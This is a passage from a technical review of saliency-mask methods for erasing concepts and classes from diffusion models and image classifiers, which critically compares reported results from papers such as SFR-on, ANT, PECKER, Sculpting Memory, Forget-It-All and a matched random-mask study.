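The CIFAR-10 diffusion model is a fairer setting because each class differs from the others. Huang and colleagues erased each of the ten classes in turn and reported figures for five. SFR-on took 50 rounds of forgetting and repair, while SalUn took 1,000 steps. Averaged over those five runs, SFR-on had a slightly better FID on the remaining classes (19.7 against 20.6), but a classifier still recognised 7.4% of its images for the cat prompt as cats, compared with 1.4% for SalUn.

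They also tested DiT, a diffusion transformer that generates images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from class labels. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased class, and the FID on other classes.

| Erased class | SalUn, recognised | SalUn, FID | SFR-on, recognised | SFR-on, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockatoo | 91.2% | 18.5 | 0% | 13.6 |
| Golden retriever | 46.1% | 25.3 | 0% | 17.8 |
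| White wolf | 0% | 15.2 | 0% | 23.3 |
| Arctic fox | 45.9% | 408.1 | 0% | 16.1 |
| Otter | 87.5% | 19.7 | 0% | 16.4 |

SFR-on erased every class in 500 rounds and kept a reasonable FID throughout, so masked unlearning can work in a transformer. The comparison with SalUn is weaker than it appears because SalUn's training was clearly unstable. With the same settings, SalUn left cockatoos almost untouched, removed white wolves completely and ruined the model when used to erase arctic foxes. Huang and colleagues ran SalUn with one image per batch and kept the retain-loss setting from CIFAR-10, which may explain much of the instability.

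The SFR-on experiments on erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 used the same two prompts as Fan and colleagues, with 1,000 images for each. NudeNet detected 1,799 exposed body parts in the unmodified model's images for the I2P prompts, 492 after Erased Stable Diffusion, 46 after SalUn and 3 after SFR-on. SFR-on ran for 200 rounds, and the other two methods for 1,000 steps each. The paper gives no FID or CLIP score for these models. Three detections would be an excellent result if the model still draws people well, but SFR-on uses gradient ascent, which often damages generators.

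None of these diffusion results isolates the effect of the mask, because SFR-on also differs from SalUn in its forgetting loss and its repair. The only diffusion ablation shows sample images from removing the cat class of CIFAR-10. Training on the forget and retain losses together removed the cats but distorted the other classes, and switching to alternating repair made those classes much clearer. Huang and colleagues then added the mask and the image weights at the same time, and the images for the cat prompt changed from rough textures to clean pictures without cats. The visible protection of other classes therefore came from the repair, before the mask was added.

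### ANT: weights that matter across many versions of a concept

A weight's score can also be misleading when it comes from a single set of similar images. For example, a weight may score highly for "nudity" only because the forget images all have the same plain background. In *Set You Straight*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) address this with ANT, a fine-tuning method they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

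ANT uses GPT-4 to write varied prompts for the concept and pairs each prompt with several random seeds. For each pair, it computes the gradient of the training loss and marks the weights whose absolute gradient exceeds a threshold. The final mask contains only the weights marked for every pair. For nudity, Donald Trump, Van Gogh's style and dogs, the number of weights in the mask levelled off after about 100 pairs.

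ANT's selection differs from averaging the gradients across prompts. With a threshold of 0.4, a weight with gradients of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 on four prompts would pass on its average of 0.7, but ANT drops it because the third gradient is too small. A weight with gradients of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 averages zero, but ANT keeps it because every gradient exceeds the threshold in magnitude.

The rule filters out weights that matter only in some settings, but it does not filter out weight B, which helps draw every picture and so passes the threshold for a nude on a beach, in a studio and in an oil painting. ANT's training loss includes terms that keep the unprompted prediction unchanged. But if the program computes the maps before training starts, those terms add nothing to the scores, because the model is still identical to the frozen copy it should match.

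ANT protects other content mainly through that loss. For early sampling steps, when the layout takes shape, the loss trains the model to follow the concept's prompt as before. For later steps, it trains the model to move away from the concept by reversing the guidance direction. For nudity, the switch comes at step 43, counting down from 50 to 1.

Li and colleagues then varied the mask. The table gives NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts.

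| Weights trained | Breasts | Genitals | Other body parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified model) | 308 | 25 | 410 | 743 |
| Whole U-Net | 136 | 11 | 148 | 295 |
| Mask from one prompt and seed | 83 | 56 | 184 | 323 |
| Mask from the intersection of many maps | 8 | 3 | 12 | 23 |

The fall from 295 to 23 is the largest effect of a mask in any of these papers, and the training objective stayed the same. It is surprising because masks are meant to protect other content and usually weaken erasure, and because training all the weights could in principle reach any solution that masked training can. The learning rate may explain the difference. ANT's is 5 × 10⁻⁴, fifty times the rate Fan and colleagues used for nudity, and a rate that suits a small set of weights may be far too high for a whole U-Net.

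The mask from a single prompt and seed is a poor substitute for SalUn's mask, which averages gradients over hundreds of images. With the single-prompt mask, the edited model produced more than twice as many exposed genitals as the unmodified model. The intersection also contains fewer weights than any single map, so the improvement could come from how few weights can change as well as from which ones can. Testing a random mask of the same size would have helped separate these two effects.

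The ablation measured only how much nudity remained. The finished ANT model had an FID of 14.44 on COCO captions, close to the unmodified model's 14.04, but Li and colleagues give no FID for the run on the whole U-Net. Their evidence on preservation comes from a different experiment, in which they erased 100 celebrities using small add-on matrices and no saliency mask. A detector recognised 77.9% of the celebrities they wanted to keep when the erasing loss covered all the sampling steps, and 88.1% with ANT's full loss. These results suggest that the mask made the erasure of nudity more thorough and that the objective improved the preservation of other celebrities.

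### Training the mask itself

The scores described so far rate each weight separately. Two neurons that can replace each other will each seem unimportant, even if the model can't draw the concept without at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead train on/off switches for neurons in FLUX.1-schnell, using the retain prompts to influence which neurons turn off.

FLUX is a flow-based generator. At each point between noise and image, it predicts a direction of travel, and the sampler follows these directions in a series of steps. Most erasure methods apply a loss to the individual steps. Zhang and colleagues compare only the finished images, using the loss

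L = average of ‖G(x, c) − G₀(x, ∅)‖² + β · average of ‖G(x, n) − G₀(x, n)‖²

G is the whole sampling process with the switches, and G₀ is the same process in the original model. Both start from the same noise x. The first term makes the image for a concept prompt c match what the original model would draw for an empty prompt. (The training pairs shown in the paper use a matching neutral prompt instead.) The second term keeps images for neutral prompts n unchanged. Turning off a neuron that matters to both concept and neutral prompts lowers the first term and raises the second, and β sets the balance between them.

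A switch that is strictly on or off has no gradient, so training uses values in between and rounds them at the end. The gradient must pass back through every sampling step, so to fit this into memory, the program stores only the result of each step and recomputes the rest when needed. Training took 400 steps on one processor.

Results varied by concept. After the edit, a detector found the erased object in 43% of images for guns, knives and drugs, compared with 78% for Erased Stable Diffusion adapted to FLUX. For superheroes such as Batman and the Hulk, the rate was 10%. Concept Ablation reached 11% on superheroes, but with a worse FID (96.5 against 44.4). For art styles the rate fell to 1%, though unmodified FLUX produced a recognisable style only 37% of the time.

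The good trade-off could come from the switches, the loss on finished images or the training data. The data clearly mattered. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts whose images had similar backgrounds with and without the concept. Without this filter, the detector found nudity in 28% of images instead of 4%. With eight training prompts instead of 20, it found nudity in 29%.

They did not fine-tune FLUX's ordinary weights with the same loss and data, a comparison that would show what the mask adds. They did compare switches in different kinds of layer, which shows that the choice of layers affects the result, but not that switching neurons off works better than adjusting them. Their software ran on only one processor, which also ruled out masks over individual weights and fine-tuning after masking.

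### PECKER: a mask for the forgetting updates only

*PECKER* (Ma, Deng and colleagues, 2026) returns to SalUn's score but changes where the mask applies. It builds on Score Forgetting Distillation (SFD), which trains a generator to imitate the original diffusion model. The generator learns to match the original's images of each retained class, but for the forgotten class it learns to match images of a substitute, such as cars instead of airplanes. The original model supplies all the examples, so the method needs no training images.

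PECKER updates only the weights that SalUn's score selects when it trains on batches of the forgotten class, but it updates the whole network on batches of retained classes. Like SalUn, it would select both A and B, so preserving retained content depends on the unmasked updates repairing any damage to B. The published algorithm writes the two kinds of update to separately named sets of weights and doesn't explain how to combine them, so anyone who implements the method will have to decide how.

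Ma and colleagues tested PECKER on Stable Diffusion and on diffusion models trained on the ten-class datasets CIFAR-10 and STL-10. SFD is the natural baseline because it is essentially PECKER without the mask.

| Dataset and method | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SFD | 93.72 | 5.71 |
| CIFAR-10, PECKER | 98.76 | 5.81 |
| STL-10, SFD | 99.15 | 20.84 |
| STL-10, PECKER | 99.54 | 19.49 |

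On CIFAR-10, the mask improved forgetting and left image quality almost unchanged. However, SFD's unlearning accuracy fluctuated during the second half of training, so the size of the gap between the two methods depends on when training stops. PECKER's accuracy was steadier, and its FID fell faster between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. These results cover only one erased class per dataset. They should also be treated with some caution because the same table lists an FID of 303 for the retrained CIFAR-10 model, which is too high for a working generator.

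The mask was meant to save training time. Ma and colleagues measure speed in steps and training images but do not report hours. Their algorithm recomputes the mask at every step, which requires an extra gradient, so a run with fewer steps may not finish sooner.

On Stable Diffusion, PECKER used 100,000 training images to erase nudity, compared with 300,000 for SFD. On the I2P prompts, 3.2% of images were inappropriate with PECKER, 11.0% with SFD and 28.5% with the unmodified model. In the celebrity tests, after PECKER erased Brad Pitt, a detector recognised him in only 0.4% of the images with faces, but 18.9% of all images had no detectable face, compared with 1.8% for SFD and 10.4% for the unmodified model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that PECKER partly forgets celebrities by removing faces. If the mask caused this, it made the erasure less selective. A model that draws fewer recognisable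 people would also produce less nudity, which could explain some of the drop in inappropriate images.

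## Masks for erasing several concepts

A developer may need to remove dozens of concepts, either in one batch or one at a time as complaints arrive. The simplest approach is to compute a separate mask for each concept, but then the share of weights that can change grows quickly. Suppose each mask frees half the weights and the masks are independent of one another. Two masks together free three quarters, because only a quarter of the weights stay frozen in both, and three masks free seven eighths. In general, n independent masks with sparsity s free this share of the weights:

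share free = 1 − sⁿ

| Concepts | 50% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 19% | 2% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 39% |

At SalUn's default of 50%, ten independent masks would leave almost nothing frozen.

### Overlaps and later edits

If the masks overlap more than independent ones would, their union grows more slowly, but different concepts can require opposite changes to the weights they share. Suppose erasing churches requires raising a weight by 0.10, while erasing parachutes requires lowering it by 0.08. Erasing both together raises the weight by only 0.02. If they are erased in turn, the second edit undoes most of the first. A mask can't resolve this conflict because it only determines whether the weight may change. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Many, Forget Right*,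 list such conflicting updates among the main reasons that large-scale erasure leaves some concepts in place or damages the model.

A single mask computed from all the forget sets together would keep the chosen sparsity. But gradients with opposite signs cancel in SalUn's score, so the mask could miss a weight that matters to both churches and parachutes.

Unrelated concepts can also share much of a mask. Li and colleagues, whose 2026 method selects whole linear layers by their activity, compared the selections for 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The selections for different buildings overlapped heavily, but the overlap also reached 0.71 for some pairs from different categories, on the same measure that Kowalczuk and colleagues used. Overlap can be smaller when a method selects individual neurons. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), "cat" and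 "cat on a table" share seven neurons, while 17 others are selected only for "cat" and 20 only for "cat on a table".

When requests arrive one after another, each edit also makes the old masks out of date, because gradients depend on the current weights. The benchmark *UnlearnCanvas* (2024) tests eight methods, including SalUn and Scissorhands, on erasing six artistic styles in sequence. Retention generally got worse, and some erased styles came back as the methods erased others. With UCE, accuracy on retained content fell from 81% to 29% at the second request. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) describes how individual erased training images can also become recoverable again after later deletions.

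Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trace the loss of other content to drift, the distance between the current weights and the original ones. Using Concept Ablation, they found that drift grew with each request when they erased concepts one at a time, but hardly grew when they went back to the original weights and erased all the concepts together. The number of training steps did not explain the difference, since the sequential model had drifted much further after six concepts even though both procedures had used 2,100 steps.

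They also tried masking as a remedy, recomputing connection sensitivity on the current model at each request and training only the highest-scoring weights. This reduced drift and preserved more of the other content than unmasked training. Styles close to the erased ones remained hard to protect, which is consistent with the overlap problem, because training can still change a shared weight if the mask selects it.

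### Sculpting Memory: a mask that changes during training

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Sculpting Memory*, go further and revise the mask during training. A warm-up phase adds up each weight's gradients, and the weights with the highest totals form the first mask. Every 100 steps, the program freezes some of the free weights and replaces them with the frozen weights that have the highest totals. Sparsity stays at 50%, and the share of the mask that the program exchanges shrinks over the run:

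share exchanged = (r/2) · (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here r is the initial share, t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. If r were 20%, the program would exchange 20% of the mask at the start, 10% halfway through and almost none at the end.

A constant sparsity limits how many weights can change at once, but not how many change over the whole run, because a weight keeps its new value when it is frozen again. In the example with 20%, the first exchange would replace a tenth of all the weights, so up to 60% could have changed by the second exchange, and the total can keep growing after that.

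The published description also doesn't specify which free weights to freeze. Its formula sums signed gradients without taking an absolute value, which leaves the same ambiguity as in Scissorhands.

The loss moves each concept, c, towards a broader category, c_s:

L = ‖ε̂(xₜ, t, c_s) − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² + α · ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c_s)‖² + β · ‖ε̂_prev(xₜ, t, c_s) − ε̂(xₜ, t, c_s)‖²

The first term has the same form as SalUn's erasing term, but SalUn's substitute can be any other class. Here a language model picked the substitute category, so a tench becomes a fish, a church becomes a building and a naked person becomes a fully dressed one. The second term is ordinary training on images of the category, which keeps the model from reducing the first term by getting worse at generating them.

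The third term is meant to preserve earlier erasures. It penalises any difference between the model's prediction and ε̂_prev, the prediction of a frozen copy saved after the previous concept was erased. The protection is indirect because the term compares the two models only on category prompts. For example, a model could produce the same pictures of fish as before and still relearn the tench.

Li and colleagues tested the method by erasing three, six or ten Imagenette classes. The table shows the share of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased classes, and its accuracy on the remaining classes.

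| Classes erased | SalUn, erased classes | Sculpting Memory, erased classes | SalUn, other classes | Sculpting Memory, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.6% | 9.3% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 27.8% | 14.0% | 79.3% | 91% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 8.4% | – | – |

Sculpting Memory erased more than SalUn in all three tests and kept more of the other classes in the two that measured them. But SalUn's results were erratic. It did worst with three classes, which should be the easiest task, and the classifier recognised chain saws in 69% of SalUn's images in the six-class test but only 7% in the ten-class test. When Fan and colleagues used SalUn to erase the same classes one at a time, it erased them almost completely. This suggests that SalUn's settings did not suit the task, as in the DiT experiments.

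Sculpting Memory also erased some classes better than others. In the ten-class test, the classifier still recognised 41% of its garbage truck images, compared with 9% for SalUn. A version of Erased Stable Diffusion removed all ten classes completely, but its images were meaningless noise.

Sculpting Memory reduced NudeNet's nudity detections on the I2P prompts from 743 to 47, and FID barely changed (14.11, against 14.04 for the unmodified model). Li and colleagues compared it with SalUn only on the 931 prompts tagged as sexual, counting detections of breasts and genitals. SalUn had none and Sculpting Memory had five. But SalUn's images had little to do with the prompts (its CLIP score was 18.77, against 30.65 for Sculpting Memory), so the lack of detections is poor evidence that it erased nudity selectively.

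To test the dynamic mask, Li and colleagues replaced it with a fixed one. Recognition of the erased classes rose from 8.4% to 17.5% with ten classes, and from 9.3% to 19.4% with three. In the ten-class test, recognition also rose as exchanges became less frequent, from 8.4% with one every 100 steps to 9.5% with one every 200, 12.5% with one every 400 and 17.5% with none. But exchanging more often, every 50 steps, also raised it, to 12.0%. These runs are fairly good evidence that updating the mask helps. They don't show that the method needs a mask, because Li and colleagues published no run that trained every weight.

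The choice of layers mattered more than the mask's sparsity. The main experiments trained only cross-attention layers. With a mask over the whole U-Net, recognition fell to 0.1%, but the CLIP score fell from 26.43 to 19.91. Freezing 20% or 80% of the U-Net instead of 50% made little difference to that score.

Two later groups tested Sculpting Memory on longer sequences. Lee and colleagues found that it initially performed much better than Concept Ablation, but after 12 concepts the model had still lost much of its ability to draw other things. George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, removed ten concepts, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 in five different orders. The table shows averages in percent, judged by a vision-language model. "Related" means concepts close to the erased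 ones. Gradient projection, from Lee and colleagues, removes the part of each update that would affect similar prompts. LACU, George and colleagues' method, replaces each prompt with the nearest safe alternative and retrains the model on neighbouring concepts.

| Method | Unlearning accuracy, after 1 | Related kept, after 1 | General kept, after 1 | Unlearning accuracy, after 10 | Related kept, after 10 | General kept, after 10 |
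|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANT | 98 | 49 | 75 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sculpting Memory | 96 | 70 | 84 | 73 | 58 | 67 |
| Gradient projection | 99 | 68 | 85 | 83 | 61 | 71 |
| LACU | 99 | 84 | 89 | 90 | 72 | 87 |

ANT's mask gave very good results when erasing nudity alone, but the model was destroyed when George and colleagues applied the method repeatedly, which also explains its perfect unlearning accuracy. Sculpting Memory avoided that collapse, but its scores fell on all three measures. Its unlearning accuracy dropped from 96% to 73%, even though the method was designed to stop concepts from returning. LACU did better without a saliency mask, so careful substitutes and training on nearby concepts may protect a model more than choosing which weights to update.

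### Forget-It-All: combining fixed masks

Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, avoid training altogether. Like ConceptPrune, their method deletes weights in the second linear layer of each feed-forward network. It computes one mask per concept and then merges them. The score for the weight from input j to output i is

score = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖ · |cos(Xⱼ, Yᵢ)|

Xⱼ and Yᵢ are the values of that input and output across all samples and image positions. The first two factors make up ConceptPrune's score. The third is the cosine similarity between Xⱼ and Yᵢ, which lowers the score when an input is strong but only weakly aligned with the output.

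The method computes this score for images with the concept ("a golf ball on the table") and without it ("a table"), and takes the contrast:

contrast = max(0, mean with concept − mean without − standard deviation without)

ConceptPrune accepts any increase in a weight's score when the concept is present. Suppose a weight scores 1.00 with the concept and 0.95 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.10. ConceptPrune could delete this weight, but here its contrast is zero because the difference is smaller than the standard deviation. Subtracting the standard deviation may matter less than this example suggests. With one sample per concept, there should be no spread to subtract, yet erasure still worked almost as well as with the usual ten.

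To find weights that respond consistently over time, Deng and colleagues average each weight's mean contrast over the sampling steps with the share of steps at which it ranks near the top of its layer (usually the top 5%). Suppose one weight has a contrast of 3.0 at one of ten steps and zero at the rest, while another has 0.2 at every step and always ranks near the top. The first has the larger total contrast, 3.0 to 2.0, but the second has the higher combined score, 0.6 to 0.2.

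The next step keeps a weight only if it ranks highly both among the weights that feed the same output and in the layer as a whole. Deng and colleagues call this spatial selection, but "spatial" refers to positions in the weight matrix. The score pools all positions in the image, so the method does not check whether a weight responds consistently across the image.

To merge the masks, the method counts how many contain each weight. It keeps weights that appear in the masks of at least a set share of the concepts (60% for objects), on the assumption that they serve image generation in general. It deletes every other selected weight. With ten object concepts, for example, it keeps weights that appear in six or more masks.

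Across the ten Imagenette classes, the masks selected 207,571 different weights, and about a fifth of these appeared in at least two masks. The edited layers have about 50 million weights, so random masks of the same sizes would share fewer than a thousand weights. The next table compares the rules Deng and colleagues tried for keeping shared weights. The CLIP score comes from COCO captions and was 31.42 before the edit.

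| Keep weights found in | Weights kept | Erased classes recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions (plain union) | 0 | 1.6% | 28.32 |
| 8 or more masks | 127 | 1.7% | 29.12 |
| 6 or more masks | 1,348 | 1.9% | 29.46 |
| 4 or more masks | 6,014 | 5.2% | 29.78 |

Sparing just 127 weights recovered about a quarter of the lost CLIP score and left the erasure almost intact, which supports the idea that a plain union does avoidable damage. Sparing 127 other weights, chosen at random from the union, would have been a useful control.

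The counting rule doesn't separate weights that help draw every picture from weights that the erased concepts share. If someone erases "naked" and "sexual" together with a 60% threshold, the rule would keep exactly the weights that appear in both masks. This problem may explain why Deng and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 80% to erase five painters, whose styles probably share many weights. With only one concept, the printed rule would delete nothing, so an implementation has to skip it.

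On all ten Imagenette classes, a classifier recognised 1.9% of the images from Forget-It-All, 7.3% from ConceptPrune and 23.2% from SalUn. SalUn had a slightly better CLIP score on COCO captions (29.93, against 29.56). SalUn's figures for each class almost exactly match those in *Sculpting Memory*. The two papers share several authors and probably reuse the same run, so they aren't two separate findings that SalUn struggles with many concepts.

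When Deng and colleagues erased five classes and kept five, the classifier recognised 2.1% of images from the erased classes and 76.7% from the kept ones. The unmodified model averaged 94.3% on those kept classes, so deleting a tiny number of weights still did considerable damage. ConceptPrune did far worse on the kept classes, at 52.4%. SalUn reached 77.4% on them, but the classifier still recognised 15.3% of images from the erased classes. That 15.3% is the average of SalUn's five individual results, although the paper gives the average as 22.3%.

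Forget-It-All also reduced recognition of the ten classes on SDXL, from 91.5% to 3.2%. Computing a mask takes about 11 seconds per concept. When Deng and colleagues extended the test to 50 object classes, image quality declined steadily, and they put the practical limit at 45.

### Training under a changing mask or merging fixed ones

On the same ten classes, Forget-It-All left 1.9% of images recognisable and Sculpting Memory left 8.4%. But the experiments used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, and Deng and colleagues did not use Sculpting Memory as a baseline. The nudity tests are easier to compare because both used version 1.4, the same detector threshold and the same prompts. Forget-It-All had 32 detections and Sculpting Memory had 47, with almost equal FID. ANT, the best mask for a single concept, had 23 on the same prompts.

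The two approaches also work best in different layers. Sculpting Memory trains cross-attention, but when Deng and colleagues pruned the value weights there, the classifier still recognised 73% of the erased classes. Training can adjust those weights to redirect a prompt towards another subject, whereas deleting a few of them apparently leaves enough of the link between the prompt and the original subject for the model to keep generating it. The best layers for pruning a concept may therefore not be the best ones for retraining it.

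Fixed masks have an advantage when requests arrive over time. A developer can compute each mask on the original model, store it, and apply a new merged mask to the original weights whenever a request arrives. The order of requests then makes no difference, and errors from one edit do not carry over into the next. Sculpting Memory instead starts each edit from the result of the last one, and Lee and colleagues saw drift build up with this procedure.

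Merged masks still interact. With ten concepts, the method keeps a weight that appears in six masks. Adding an eleventh concept raises the threshold to seven, so the method deletes that weight if the new concept doesn't involve it. The number of deleted weights also grows with the number of concepts, and Deng and colleagues expect image quality to suffer once there are hundreds of concepts. They plan to add fine-tuning to repair the damage.

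## Saliency masks against random masks

If a saliency mask works because it finds the weights a concept depends on, a random mask of the same size should do worse. Fan and colleagues tested this only with a few pictures from a small diffusion model, where the random mask did more damage. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison much more carefully, though on image classifiers. It kept SalUn's training loss, schedule and computing budget fixed and changed only the mask.

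### The matched comparison

Habbati and colleagues used ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On each dataset, they erased ten classes, one at a time, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Each run combined random labelling on the forgotten class with ordinary training on the others, for ten epochs at SalUn's published learning rate for CIFAR-10. They compared four choices of which weights to update: the half with the largest forget gradients (SalUn's mask), a random half, the half with the most diagonal Fisher information, and all of them.

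A weight can still change after a mask sets its gradient to zero, because momentum keeps moving it in the direction of its earlier steps and weight decay shrinks it. The program therefore held every frozen weight at its original value and cleared its momentum at each step.

After unlearning, the classifiers never gave a forgotten image its old label. Two further tests checked whether the forgotten class could still be recognised from the 512 numbers (features) that the network computes just before its final layer. Prototype recovery averages the features of five images from the forgotten class, then counts how many new images of that class lie closest to this average. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the features of labelled images from every class, and its score is how many images of the forgotten class it gets right. The table shows prototype recovery in percent, where a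 higher value means that the features retain more information about the class.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Unlearned, SalUn's mask | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Unlearned, random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Unlearned, Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| Unlearned, no mask | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained model | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained network | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the forgotten class was almost as easy to recover after unlearning as before, regardless of which weights had changed. The gap of about 52 points to the retrained model may be somewhat inflated, because the original models trained for 182 epochs and the retrained ones for 40. Longer training tends to pull each class into a tighter cluster. This difference in training does not affect the comparison between masks.

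### Testing for equivalence

Two methods can fail to differ significantly just because the experiment was too small. Habbati and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test known as TOST (two one-sided tests). It starts from the assumption that the methods differ by at least a set margin, here 5 percentage points, and asks whether the data rule this out in both directions. Let d be the average difference between two masks over the ten classes, and SE its standard error, a measure of how far d would typically stray by chance. The masks count as equivalent if

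(d + 5)/SE > 1.83 and (d − 5)/SE < −1.83

where 1.83 is the usual 5% cutoff for ten paired observations. The observed d between SalUn's mask and the random mask on CIFAR-10 was −0.6. With an SE of 1, the two ratios would be 4.4 and −5.6, and the masks would pass. With an SE of 3, they would be 1.47 and −1.87, and the test would be undecided even though d was the same.

Habbati and colleagues set the margin in advance, just above the 3 to 4 points by which recovery on CIFAR-10 varies from seed to seed. They averaged each class over its three seeds before testing, so that repeated runs of one class did not count as separate evidence. Every pair of masks they compared on CIFAR-10 passed the test (p < 0.001).

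The results on CIFAR-100 were less conclusive. SalUn's mask and the random mask differed by only 1.2 points, but the test did not pass (p = 0.08), so a true difference of slightly more than 5 points remains possible. Results varied widely between seeds. With the random mask, for example, recovery of the "tank" class was 54.5%, 13.1% and 29.9% in the three runs. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to get a conclusive result. Prototype recovery is also a weaker measure of memory here, because the retrained model scored only three points above an untrained network. CIFAR-100's classes are narrow and look alike, and even a network that has never learned a class can pick up its rough colours and textures from five images.

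The linear probe results varied less. No two masks differed by more than 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 or 0.6 points on CIFAR-100, and every comparison passed the equivalence test. The small differences are better evidence that the masks perform alike than the passed tests are, because a 5-point margin is wide for this measure. The probe recognised 98.0% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images after SalUn and 91.8% in the retrained model, compared with 92.5% and 87.4% on CIFAR-100. A method could therefore close most of the gap to retraining and still count as equivalent to one that closed none of it.

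Habbati and colleagues also varied the mask size, letting 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the weights change on three CIFAR-10 classes. The differences between saliency and random masks stayed small, and neither was consistently ahead.

The study doesn't report accuracy on the retained classes for saliency masks against random ones, so it leaves open whether saliency masks do less damage to other classes, as SalUn's pictures suggested. It is good evidence, though, that SalUn's choice of weights does not make a classifier forget more deeply than a random choice does.

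The program in these experiments also probably gave every forgotten image the next label in CIFAR-10's list instead of a random one. Habbati and colleagues found that, after unlearning, most images from a forgotten class received the same wrong label with SalUn's mask, a random mask or no mask, and they attribute this to the geometry of the features. But that label was always the next one in the list. Airplanes became automobiles, automobiles became birds, and trucks, which come last, became airplanes. Random labels should have scattered the images over nine classes. The comparison is still fair because all the masks had the same treatment, but the forgotten classes may have been easier to recover, since training that calls every airplane an automobile does not break up the cluster of airplanes.

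### Where the gradients and masks fall

Habbati and colleagues explain the equivalence mainly by the gradients, which direct the changes to the late layers even without a mask, so a mask has little influence. A ResNet-18 has four stages of layers followed by a final classification layer. Before unlearning, stages 3 and 4 and the final layer accounted for about 92% of the gradient energy (the sum of the squared forget gradients) on CIFAR-10, and 81% on CIFAR-100. The gradients on the retain set were distributed similarly, so this concentration in the late layers is a general property of the trained network. After unlearning, with or without a mask, the activations had hardly changed in the first three stages but had changed a lot in stage 4.

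"Concentration" overstates this, because those late layers also contain most of the network's weights. Stages 3 and 4 and the final layer hold about 94% of them, calculated from the shares that Habbati and colleagues list for SalUn's mask. On CIFAR-10, these layers therefore have almost exactly the gradient energy that their size would predict, and on CIFAR-100 they have less. Habbati and colleagues also present as confirmation that SalUn's mask places 92% of its selected weights in these layers, but a random mask would place about 94% there. SalUn selects 47.6% of the weights in stage 4 and two thirds of those in stage 1.

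A simpler version of the conclusion about masks still holds. Any mask that lets half of the network's weights change will include roughly half of the weights in stage 4, and in these experiments it didn't matter which half.

Their other explanation is that the masks are not specific to a class. They measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. If two masks each select half of the weights independently, a quarter of the weights are in both and three quarters are in at least one, so the overlap expected by chance is

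(1/4) ÷ (3/4) = 1/3

For masks that each select a share r of the weights, the same reasoning gives r² ÷ (2r − r²), or r/(2 − r). On CIFAR-10, SalUn's masks for different classes had an average overlap of 0.397. Habbati and colleagues convert this into a "specificity index", which is the overlap beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

(0.397 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) = 0.096

The name is confusing, because the index would be 1 if every class had the same mask and 0 if the masks were unrelated. A value of 0.096 means the masks for different classes are nearly unrelated. About 57% of the weights selected for airplanes are also selected for another class, compared with 50% by chance. These figures, from Habbati and colleagues, are evidence against their own claims that the masks overlap heavily and that SalUn would select largely the same weights for any class.

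They reason that a class's mask contains no signal specific to the class because it overlaps as much with a mask from the retain set (0.395) as with another class's mask. That doesn't follow either, because masks that differ between classes could mark weights specific to each class or could be mostly noise. Telling these apart would require computing two masks for one class from separate halves of its images and measuring their overlap. The closest test kept the forget images but scrambled their labels, and the overlap was 0.674. This suggests that the mask depends heavily on the images, but because the test reused the same images, it can't show whether the mask would be stable for new images of the class.

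Habbati and colleagues also report that SalUn's masks overlap with independent random masks at almost exactly the chance level, and take this as a sign that the selected weights are no different from random ones. But any mask would give this result, because a random half of the network contains about half of any fixed set of weights, even a perfectly chosen one.

The Fisher mask adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because it selected nearly the same weights as SalUn's mask, with an overlap of 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. Habbati and colleagues also tried a contrastive mask, based on the difference between the forget and retain gradients. It was hardly more specific to its class and was even more concentrated in stage 4, but they tested only one class with one seed. That is too little evidence to judge ratio masks like SFR-on's, which also use a different formula.

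### Forgetting without the last layers

If forgetting depends on the late layers, a classifier with those layers frozen should be unable to forget. Habbati and colleagues tested this by freezing stage 4 and the final layer and training only the earlier stages, about a quarter of the weights. (Stage 3, which they count as late in the 92% figure, was free to change.)

The classifiers still forgot the class in all 60 runs. Accuracy on it fell to between 0% and 4%, while accuracy on the retained classes matched that of the retrained model. Forgetting took longer on CIFAR-100, with a median of two to three epochs instead of one. Changing the early weights alters the activations that reach the late layers, which is enough to change the label. Forgetting at the output therefore does not require changing the late layers, and the paper acknowledges that this contradicts part of its own explanation.

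| Weights that could change | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–3 only | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| SalUn's mask | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| All, retrained without the class | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

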